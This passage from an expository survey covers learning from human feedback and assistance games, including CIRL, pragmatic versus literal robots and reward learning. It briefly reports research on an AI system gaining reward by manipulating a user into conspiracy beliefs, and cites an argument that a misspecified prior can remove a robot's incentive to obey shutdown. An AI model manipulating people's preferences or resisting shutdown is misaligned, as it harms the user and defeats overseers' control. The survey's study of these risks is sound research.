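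COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the method that MacGlashan and colleagues developed, treats feedback as an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average action value in state s under the agent's current policy. On the lava grid from the first section, stepping away from the goal was worth about 0.66, stepping towards it 0.81 and stepping into the pit −200. If the agent nearly always steps into the pit in this state but plays well elsewhere, stepping away from the goal has an advantage of about 200 and deserves strong praise. Once the agent reliably steps towards the goal, stepping away has an advantage of −0.15 and deserves mild criticism. The advantage of stepping towards the goal approaches zero as the agent learns to do it reliably, so the teacher can gradually stop praising it.

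After feedback f on an action, COACH changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises it fastest, and α sets the step size. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from gaining an edge merely because the agent tries them more often. If f equals the advantage on average, these updates lead towards a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might still be better.

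One of the researchers used COACH to teach the wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, although the robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. For one behaviour, the researcher first taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and rewarded the whole approach. The robot afterwards went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that combined several parts. The only trainer was an expert who knew how the algorithm worked, so the demonstration doesn't show how well ordinary users would do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

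The dog experiment supports COACH's general idea better than its formula. If a dog always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet people rated that step −18.3. They rated it less harshly when the dog had previously used the best route, whereas the formula predicts a harsher rating. Teachers evidently considered both the dog's past behaviour and whether the step itself was right.

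An agent may therefore need to learn from several kinds of feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) studies three: one-step rewards, right-or-wrong labels and advantages. It shows that COACH can settle on a poor policy under the first two because COACH ignores the discount factor, and it presents a variant, E-COACH, with convergence proofs for all three. In a small grid world, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with each kind of feedback, while TAMER did badly with one-step rewards because it ignores future rewards. The proof for labels has a gap in practice, because it assumes that the best possible total is 1 + γ + γ² and so on, with a term for every future step. If the run ends at the goal, the sum ends too, and Fido can again get more reward by looping than by reaching the goal.

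### Praise for what comes next

All four readings treat "good" as a comment on something the agent has done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people also use praise to guide what the agent does next. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. They could reward her with a slider and attach a reward to a particular object. The researchers described these rewards as feedback and told participants that they could not give Sophie instructions.

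Even so, 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. No correct sequence of actions included that state, so the reward could only have meant "use this next". Sophie's Q-learning algorithm credited the reward to the action she had just taken.

About 70% of all rewards were positive. Most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes. Some participants believed that she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that others may have stopped criticizing her because it had no visible effect.

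People also changed their methods as they learned how Sophie worked. Many stopped attaching rewards to objects once they saw that it made no difference. They gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, apparently because they noticed that feedback helped. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues' study, where praise faded after the dog had mastered the task, but it means that an agent cannot treat a change in the amount of praise as a simple measure of its progress. All but one participant taught Sophie successfully, so an agent can misread feedback and still learn, at least in a task of this size.

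### Silence and doubt

TAMER, Advise and COACH all leave the policy unchanged when the teacher is silent, but silence can be informative. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) describes SABL, an algorithm by Robert Loftin and colleagues, as inferring what silence means from the teacher's past feedback.

A teacher might praise 90% of right actions but criticise only 20% of wrong ones. Her silence is then evidence that the action was wrong, because she is silent after 80% of wrong actions and only 10% of right ones, which makes silence eight times as likely after a wrong action. If a teacher has the opposite habits, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was right. The agent doesn't know the teacher's habits at first, so it estimates them together with the desired policy. It uses *expectation maximisation*, which alternates between estimating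 the hidden quantities from the current best guess and using those estimates to improve the guess.

He and colleagues object that SABL treats all wrong actions alike and expects praise only for the best one. A teacher who can't tell two nearly equal actions apart may praise either. In their own model, the chance of praise declines gradually with the distance between the agent's action a and the teacher's preferred action a*:

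P(praise) = μ × exp(−(a − a*)² / (2σ²))

Here μ is the chance of praise for the preferred action, and σ sets how tolerant the teacher is. If μ is 0.9 and σ is 1, the teacher praises the preferred action 90% of the time, an action one step away 55% of the time and an action two steps away 12% of the time. The teacher is more likely to criticize actions that are further away, and stays silent in the remaining cases. The algorithm learns σ as well as a*.

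Forty students used this system to set a lamp with ten brightness levels for reading, watching videos and talking. It found the preferred level in 6.0 steps on average, compared with 8.2 for a version of SABL. Picking levels directly took students 7.9 steps, more than judging the system's choices, partly because they overshot, for example by switching from too bright to very dark. The lamp suits the model unusually well, because its settings lie on a scale and the teacher's preference presumably stays the same during training. Actions such as "turn left" and "pick up the bowl" have no obvious distance between them. The model also doesn't allow for teachers who judge an action by what the agent did before.

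### When the signals themselves are unknown

So far the agent has known at least which signals are praise and which are criticism. Jonathan Grizou and colleagues dropped this assumption too. In their work, which Najar and Chetouani summarise, a robot learned what spoken words meant while working out which task the teacher wanted. The words could be instructions or evaluations. A later version interpreted feedback from recordings of the teacher's brain activity.

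The robot has to work out the task and the meanings of the teacher's signals together, because it needs each to find the other. It can do this because it starts with a list of possible tasks and a planner that computes the right actions for each one. It can then check which task would give the teacher's signals the most consistent meanings.

Suppose a robot stands at the foot of a T-shaped corridor and knows that its goal is at the end of either the left or the right arm. After each move, the teacher says "ba" or "du", one of which means "correct" and the other "wrong". In the crossbar, the robot moves left and hears "du", then moves right and hears "ba". Either the goal is on the right and "ba" means "correct", or the goal is on the left and "ba" means "wrong". More moves along the crossbar would never settle which is true, because both explanations would fit the teacher's responses equally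 well.

The robot can resolve the ambiguity in the stem of the T, where moving up is correct wherever the goal is. If it hears "ba" there, "ba" must mean "correct" and the goal must be in the right arm. Working out both the signals and the task therefore depends on the teacher using signals consistently and on the possible tasks not being perfect mirror images of each other. If the teacher occasionally uses the wrong word, the robot needs more examples and has to weigh probabilities, for which Grizou and colleagues also used expectation maximisation.

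Najar and Chetouani describe other systems that begin with different prior knowledge. One started from a few signals with known meanings and used them to interpret new ones. Others used rewards to learn what a gesture meant. For example, if a gesture appears in ten states and the agent learns from experience that turning left is best in eight of them, it can conclude by majority vote that the gesture means "turn left". This requires a reward or some other feedback that the agent already understands. Grizou and colleagues' robot needs neither, but it depends on its list of possible tasks. If the teacher wants something that isn't on the list, the robot may settle on the listed task that makes the signals look most consistent.

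## How should an agent act when only the teacher knows the shared goal?

Often the teacher works on the task too, rather than only commenting on it as in most of the cases so far. For example, a cook might chop vegetables while a kitchen robot fetches ingredients. Both are working toward the same meal, but only the cook knows which dish it is. The robot has to help before it is sure of the goal, and it can use whatever the cook does as a clue.

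### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, set out an early model of this situation, after publishing a first version in 2007. A person picks a goal from a known list. The assistant sees the person's actions but not the goal, and the two take turns. After each of the person's actions, the assistant updates its probability for every goal:

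P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(action | state, goal)

It then chooses the help that promises the most reward on average over the goals, or does nothing if no help seems worthwhile.

Twelve graduate students tried the assistant in a grid of 49 cells, where they had to fetch wood, food or gold. Each cell had four doors, and the assistant could open one before the student moved. It saved 51% to 55% of the actions a perfect player would have needed without help. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the savings were 54% to 64%.

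In the door game, a wrong guess does no harm because the student can ignore the open door. For tasks like this, Fern and colleagues prove that a simple rule works well: offer the help that suits the most probable goals among those that still fit the person's behaviour. Each time the person turns down an offer, the total probability of the goals still possible falls by at least half. With eight equally likely goals, the person rejects at most three offers. For general tasks, Fern and Tadepalli showed in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that finding the best assistant can take an impractical amount of computation.

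The model treats the person's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment, so P(action | state, goal) doesn't depend on what the assistant believes. But a cook who sees the robot reach for the wrong vegetable may hold up the right one to correct what the robot seems to believe.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the human a player in her own right. Their assistance game has seven ingredients:

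- a set of states s
- a set of actions for the human, a_H, and another for the robot, a_R
- the probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) of each next state
- a set Θ of possible values of θ, the *reward parameter*, which stands for the human's goal
- one reward function for both players, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
- a prior P₀(s, θ), which gives the probability of each combination of starting state and goal
- a discount factor γ

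The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. Both then earn the same reward, but the robot doesn't see it. If it did, it could learn the goal from the reward, as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

Because the robot and the human share a reward, both get more of it if the robot finds out θ. The robot therefore has a reason to learn, and the human has a reason to teach and no reason to mislead. Nobody has to program these motives separately, but they depend on there being only one human. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different payoffs. Each of them may gain by misrepresenting her preferences, as voters sometimes do, although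 choosing a bad option to do so also has a downside for her.

The robot in an assistance game has one permanent objective, to maximise the human's reward, and only its estimate of the reward parameter θ changes. This is different from adopting the human's reward function as its own. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. If a robot watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted the inferred reward function, it would try to get coffee for itself rather than for the person.

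A second difference is that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes the human acts as she would if the robot were not there. If she made coffee efficiently, she would not explain where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. In the game, she can explain these things, the robot can ask what the button with the steam symbol does, and it can try making a cup while she watches, even if the first one turns out badly. These actions lower the reward now but raise it later, so they can be part of the best strategy.

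### What the robot needs to remember

Planning in an assistance game looks circular because the human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on what she would have done if θ had been different. Problems in which several players hold private information are among the hardest in planning. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

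Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single player, an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "if you want soup, chop tomatoes, and if you want salad, chop spinach". The human applies the rule to her own goal. If she chops tomatoes, the coordinator can conclude that she wants soup, because it wrote the rule.

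The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a one-player problem in which part of the state is hidden. The full state is the pair (s, θ), so a kitchen with ten states and four possible recipes has 40 full states. For every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a plan that earns the same total reward.

The robot can therefore play optimally if it knows only the current state and its belief about θ, the probability it assigns to each goal. If two histories lead to the same state and belief, the same possibilities remain open, so the robot can act the same way after both. Computation is still a problem, because with three human actions and four recipes, the coordinator has 3⁴ = 81 rules to choose from at each step. The next section covers faster methods.

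### Paperclips and staples

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how incentives work for a human and a robot. The human needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

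Suppose the human acts as an expert who ignores the robot. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. If the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Because it learns nothing more before it acts, its best option is to treat θ as 0.25. By that estimate, 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

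Now let θ be 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. The table shows the total she gets from each of her two sensible moves.

| Human makes | Value of her items | Robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By making one of each she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot. In general, two staples lead to a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), and one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. The two are equal when

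92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

When θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554), the human does best to make one of each. The robot should still respond as before, because one of each now means that θ is in this range, where the average is still 0.5, and two staples mean that θ is below 0.446. Neither player can improve by changing policy alone.

A human can therefore sometimes teach better by departing from expert behaviour, even when the robot expects an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers of robots that learn from demonstrations to expect this from experienced users. The benefit in this example is small, however, because the human's choice changes only when she is nearly indifferent. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises from 69 to about 69.3.

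### Demonstrations on a grid

To see whether teaching matters more in a larger task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid with areas of high and low reward. The human steered the robot for the first half, and then the robot restarted from a random square and acted alone. Rewards depended on either three or ten features, each strongest at a known point on the grid and fading with distance. Their weights made up θ.

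An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there. The robot learned where that spot was and little else, which is not much use to a robot that starts somewhere else. For an instructive demonstration, the simulated human worked out how much of each feature the robot would expect to see on average from someone with her θ. She then chose the path that maximised

(reward along the path) − η × (mismatch with those expected amounts)²

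where η sets how much she cares about teaching. In the example that the researchers show, this path visited both areas of high reward.

They tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights with three features and 500 with ten. In both cases, instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and a more accurate estimate of the reward function. This supports the lesson of the paperclip example in a task where the human has much more to convey. But the simulated human knew which learning algorithm the robot used and planned her path around it, which few real users could do.

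A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, on a scale that works like β in the first section. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the path, and one that expected perfection learned less because many different reward functions have the same best path. The first section showed that overrating a teacher is harmful when she makes mistakes. It was also harmful here, where her path was deliberate, because a robot that expects only perfect paths cannot interpret a detour to the second-best area.

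The robot can also act so that the human's behaviour reveals more about the goal. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a robot that commits to a policy first, after which the human responds to it. For example, the robot unlocks certain doors in a maze, and the human then walks to a target that only she knows. Her first steps don't show which of two possible targets she is heading for if both lie down the same corridor, so the robot learns more by unlocking doors that lead to them in different directions. In experiments with mazes and random environments, varying the environment in this way gave the robot a much better estimate of the reward than watching the human in a fixed one.

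### A human who is still finding out what she wants

All of these results assume that the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. Someone rearranging her desk may be trying out layouts to see what works, and a robot that treats each layout as a considered preference will infer the wrong goal.

In Chan and colleagues' model, each of several options has an unknown chance of giving a reward. In each round, the human suggests an option, the robot decides which one to take, and only the human sees whether it gave a reward. The researchers simulated 50 rounds with four options and five ways in which a human might learn. They trained one robot to help each kind of learner and another to help a human who already knows the best option but sometimes makes mistakes. The table shows how much reward each robot added compared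 with the human acting alone.

| How the human chooses | Robot knows how she learns | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, occasionally a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same option after a reward, another one after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising options she is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
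| Near-optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four cases out of five, the human did worse with a robot that assumed she already knew her preferences than with no help. The robot's mistake can reinforce itself. If a good option disappoints at first by chance, the human avoids it, the robot infers that she dislikes it, and neither tries it again. Even a robot with the correct model of the human slightly reduced performance when she was a near-optimal learner, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the robot.

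The robot helped most with a human who repeats a choice after a reward and switches otherwise. On her own, she never settles on the best option. But the robot can always tell from her next suggestion whether the last choice was rewarded, so it can learn almost as if it saw the rewards. With its help, her regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. As with the paperclips, the learner who does best alone is not necessarily the easiest to help. Chan and colleagues did not test real people, so it is unclear which of these learners, if any, resembles an actual user.

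### A goal that changes

The human's goals may also change over time, but an assistance game treats θ as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The objective of maximising the human's reward doesn't settle which of these requests the assistant should follow.

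The problem gets worse if the assistant can change the goal itself. In another example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he believes them. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, three rounds of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over any period longer than two rounds, the system gets the highest total by converting him.

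Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences prevents this conversion, but if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and he will remain a believer. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, and find that each either rewards influence that seems undesirable or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. They also point out that the same numbers can describe a different situation in which the influence seems welcome, so the designer can't decide from the mathematics alone which of Bob's preferences the system should serve.

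### A goal that is missing from the prior

A robot in an assistance game can only discover goals to which its prior gives some probability, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. The robot in the previous section that started from a list of possible tasks had the same limit. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her. The robot has no concept of distance from people, but it does measure its distance from the table, which the push changed, so it wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

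Uncertainty about the goal doesn't protect the robot here. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) argues that even methods that keep a probability for every goal on the list assume that one of them is right. The 2018 paper proposes that the robot first estimate how relevant a correction is to the goals it can represent, and learn less from it if the relevance is low. The robot would still not know what the push meant, but it would be less likely to learn something false. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that errors in the prior or in the list of reward functions can also remove a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command, which a later section discusses.

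### Agreeing on what actions mean

The last premise is that both players follow the same joint plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the best pair of policies as what the two can achieve if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, but concede that nobody can program a human to follow her half. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a human who presses a red or blue button to request a red or blue object. Pressing red for red works, but so does pressing red for blue, if both players expect it. If they expect different conventions, the robot brings the wrong object every time. People usually settle on the more obvious convention, though nothing in the mathematics of the game makes it better than the other.

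A robot that doesn't know the goal has to infer it from the human's ordinary actions. A *literal* robot assumes that the human acts as an expert who ignores the robot, while a *pragmatic* robot assumes that she chooses her actions partly to inform it. In Fisac and colleagues' simulated kitchen, the human wants soup but the robot expects salad. When the human waits instead of adding spinach, the literal robot misses the hint, but the pragmatic one infers that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad.

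With four recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), the pragmatic robot and its human cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the literal pair. With a very erratic human (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. But the simulated human always behaved exactly as her robot assumed, so these results show what teaching can achieve when the robot's assumptions about the human are correct.

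*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a simpler game to show why a literal robot can be impossible to correct. A human and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one on top and one at the side, in either order. The human places the third block and the robot places the last.

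Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 20%, and the human wants it. She places her block at the side. To a literal robot, this is certain if she wants the wide shape and has a 50% chance if she wants the tall one, so the probability of the wide shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape, so it puts the last block on top and spoils the wide one. If the human places her own block on top instead, she spoils the wide shape herself. More generally, she can't get the wide shape if the robot's initial probability for it is below 1/3, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help.

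A pragmatic robot reasons one step further. A human who wanted the tall shape would have started with the top block, which leaves no doubt, rather than a side block, which leaves the robot some chance of error. The robot therefore infers that a side block means the wide shape. This signal doesn't reduce the reward, whereas the one in the paperclip game reduced it by 0.02. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal that doesn't reduce the reward, this single round of reasoning gives an optimal joint plan.

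The same reasoning can fail if the human isn't signalling. Someone who wants the tall shape and ignores the robot will place her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wide shape. Since the starting probability of the wide shape is 20%, the pragmatic robot fails 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time with such people and never with people who signal. The literal robot fails whenever the human wants the wide shape, which is 20% of the time with either group. The pragmatic robot therefore does better in this game only if more than half of the people signal.

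Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove a general version of this asymmetry. In any game with a shared reward, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. A teaching human with a pragmatic robot
2. A teaching human with a literal robot
3. A literal human with a literal robot
4. A literal human with a pragmatic robot

The proof has three steps. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teaching human, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. A teaching human by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human would, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth. Taking a teacher literally is therefore a safer mistake for the robot than treating a literal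 human as a teacher.

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on recorded behaviour from 60 people moving through grids with coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted two points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that a learner would study their path and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. The pragmatic robot did worst with people who were not teaching, as the theorem predicts. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, but that difference was not statistically significant.

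One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot still did better in the simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways. A more accurate model may not solve the problem, since Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting people's actions but worse for inferring their goals.

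Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend pragmatic robots for a different reason. They argue that these robots respond more strongly to what the human does, and so give her more control over the outcome, even if the robots' model of her is inaccurate. This is true in the block game, where she can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, while the literal robot may prevent her from getting the wide one. But to use that control, she has to know that the pragmatic robot will treat a block at the side as a request for the wide shape.

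## What is gained by acting under an unknown shared goal, and can it be computed?

In an assistance game, the robot learns the human's goal while it helps her. *Reward learning* splits these jobs between two modules. The first estimates what the human wants, and the second acts on that estimate. The estimate can include probabilities for many reward functions, so both designs allow for uncertainty, but only the assistance game lets the robot plan its learning and its actions together.

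### Why not learn the goal first?

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares the two designs. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah explained the difference using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office and the robot can't reach her, so it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. But all three pies need the same crust, so the robot can make that first, wait for Alice, ask her which pie she wants and then add the filling.

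Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice gets home in 40 minutes. The crust takes 40 minutes, and filling and baking take another 60. The right pie is worth 10 to her and a wrong one 1, and every ten minutes she waits at home lowers the value by 0.5.

| Plan | Pie ready after | Expected value of the pie | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling | 100 minutes | 4 | 3 | 1 |
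| Wait, ask, then start | 140 minutes | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Make the crust, ask, then fill it | 100 minutes | 10 | 3 | 7 |

A reward-learning robot can choose only between the first two plans. Its acting module treats the current estimate as final, so it never plans around an answer that will come later. Alternating ten steps of learning with ten of acting doesn't solve the problem, because the modules still don't share their plans. The acting module might fill the crust with its best guess just before the learning module asks Alice.

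Planning both together also shows the robot which questions are worth asking. In Shah's example, a reward-learning robot asks Alice when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and finally where she would hide if aliens came from Mars. All three answers would tell it something about her reward function. An assistance robot asks only if the answer could change what it does. The value of a question is

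(expected value of the best plan after the answer) − (value of the best plan without it)

Ignoring waiting time, this is 10 − 4 = 6 for the filling. It is 0 for the paint and the aliens, as long as the robot has no plans that involve either. If an alien landing becomes likely, the robot can still ask then.

The robot can also learn from what the human does anyway. While it loads the dishwasher, it may see her collecting ingredients for a pie and fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward-learning robot can learn from watching too, but it would watch her bake a whole pie before helping with the next one.

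These advantages disappear if all communication happens before any action, because assistance is then equivalent to reward learning. They also assume a robot that solves its planning problem perfectly. Shah said that the paper is about whether optimal behaviour is what people would want, not how to produce it.

### Solving the game exactly

A perfect robot has to track the probability of every goal the human might have and plan for how each observation would change those probabilities. The imaginary coordinator from the previous section also has to choose a rule for the human. With three actions, there are 81 possible rules for four recipes and 59,049 for ten.

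*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to avoid comparing all these rules. A *Bellman update*, the basic step in this kind of planning, calculates the value of a situation from the immediate reward of each move and the value of the situations that may follow. The new version uses the fact that the human knows her goal.

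Suppose the robot has fixed its plan: it will fetch a pot if she chops tomatoes, a salad bowl if she chops spinach and nothing if she waits. The robot's response depends only on the action it sees, so a human who wants soup can choose her best action without considering what she would have done if she wanted salad. With made-up totals for this plan, her choices might look like this:

| Goal | Chop tomatoes | Chop spinach | Wait |
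|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Salad | 1 | 8 | 3 |

The highest number in each row gives the best rule: tomatoes for soup, spinach for salad. The standard update would compare all nine possible rules to reach the same answer. If V(θ, a) is the total for goal θ and action a, and b(θ) is the robot's probability for that goal, then

max over rules of Σ b(θ) V(θ, rule(θ)) = Σ b(θ) × (max over a of V(θ, a))

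With four recipes, the planner now evaluates 12 totals instead of 81 rules, and with ten recipes it evaluates 30 instead of 59,049. The best joint plan stays the same. The designer can also replace the maximum in each row with the formula for a noisily rational teacher, so the method no longer requires the human to be perfect.

The planner still has to compare many possible robot plans for every belief the robot might form. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider this kind of planning too slow for a robot to do while it works with someone, even with the exponential saving.

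### When one exchange is enough

Their own method works for games in which a single human action can reveal the goal. In the block game from the previous section, for example, a pragmatic robot can infer which shape the human wants from whether she places her block at the side or on top.

The method finds the pragmatic robot's policy by imagining four players in turn:

1. a human who ignores the robot
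2. a noisily rational literal robot that expects this human
3. a teaching human who chooses the action that gets the best result from the literal robot
4. a pragmatic robot that expects the teaching human

Suppose each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one −1, and the literal robot has a rationality parameter of 1. The wide shape again starts with a probability of 20%, which rises to 1/3 after a block at the side. The literal robot then places its own block at the side 34% of the time. After a block on top, it is certain that she wants the tall shape, but still makes a mistake 12% of the time. The teaching human can therefore expect these rewards:

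| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Each goal has a different best action, so the pragmatic robot can tell from one block what the human wants. This works only because the literal robot sometimes chooses a response other than the one it thinks best. If it never did, it would build the tall shape after either action. Both actions would then be worth 0 to a human who wants the wide shape and 2 to one who wants the tall shape, so the pragmatic robot couldn't tell from the action which shape she wants.

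How often the imagined literal robot makes mistakes also matters if the human is not perfectly rational. With β = 10 for the human and β = 1 for the literal robot, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's probability for the wide shape from 20% to 95%. If β is 10 for both, the probability barely changes, because the two actions then differ in value by less than 0.003 for the human.

The calculation takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, about as long as planning for a known goal. The algorithm first checks the two conditions for an optimal joint plan, that every goal has its own signal and that signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The paperclip game fails the second condition because signalling reduces the reward there. A kitchen with three actions and four recipes fails the first because it has too few actions to give each recipe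 its own. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to later work the games in which an action only narrows down the goals.

The method was also tested only on simulated humans. Computing the pragmatic policy quickly doesn't make it safer to assume that real people are teaching, and that assumption was the problem in Milli and Dragan's experiment.

### How close can an efficient method come?

A human and an assistant who work together many times can learn to coordinate from experience. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well they can do this with a practical amount of computation. In each of T rounds, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot in the original assistance game, this assistant sees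 the reward.

*Assistance regret* compares the players with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. One policy gives the human an action for each preference, and the other gives the assistant a response to each action. For a chosen fraction α,

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward earned)

Suppose the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds and the players earned 600. With α = 1, their regret is 300. With α = 0.632, it is −31, so they earned more than 63.2% of the best total.

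With 20 possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10³⁰ pairs of policies to consider. As in Malik and colleagues' update, the human's policy is easy to find once the assistant's is fixed, because she can choose the best action for each preference separately. The difficult part is choosing the assistant's response to each of her actions. She selects among these responses through her choice of action, so adding a response helps less if a similar one is already available.

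Problems with such diminishing returns are called *submodular*, and efficient methods can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best result. One standard method adds options gradually and closes the gap to the best result at a rate at least as large as the gap itself, so after one unit of time, at most 1/e of the initial gap remains, or about 37%.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn this into learning algorithms for both players. With α = 1 − 1/e, the regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the rate improves to √T, which is nearly the best possible. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP. That would mean randomised algorithms could quickly solve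 every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which computer scientists widely doubt.

This barrier concerns the hardest games. In the block game, for example, the players can achieve the full reward. The guarantees also take many rounds to become useful. With ten actions per player, and the unstated constant in the formulas set to 1, the first bound falls below the trivial limit of T only after about 10¹⁴ rounds, and the second after about three billion. These are worst-case bounds, so actual learning may be much faster.

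The human must also follow an algorithm, which plans for both players, carries out her half of the plan and rarely changes it, so that the assistant has time to adapt. Her preferences may vary from round to round, but they must not depend on what happened earlier. This excludes people like Bob in the previous section, whose preferences change because of what an AI system shows him.

### Building houses in Minecraft

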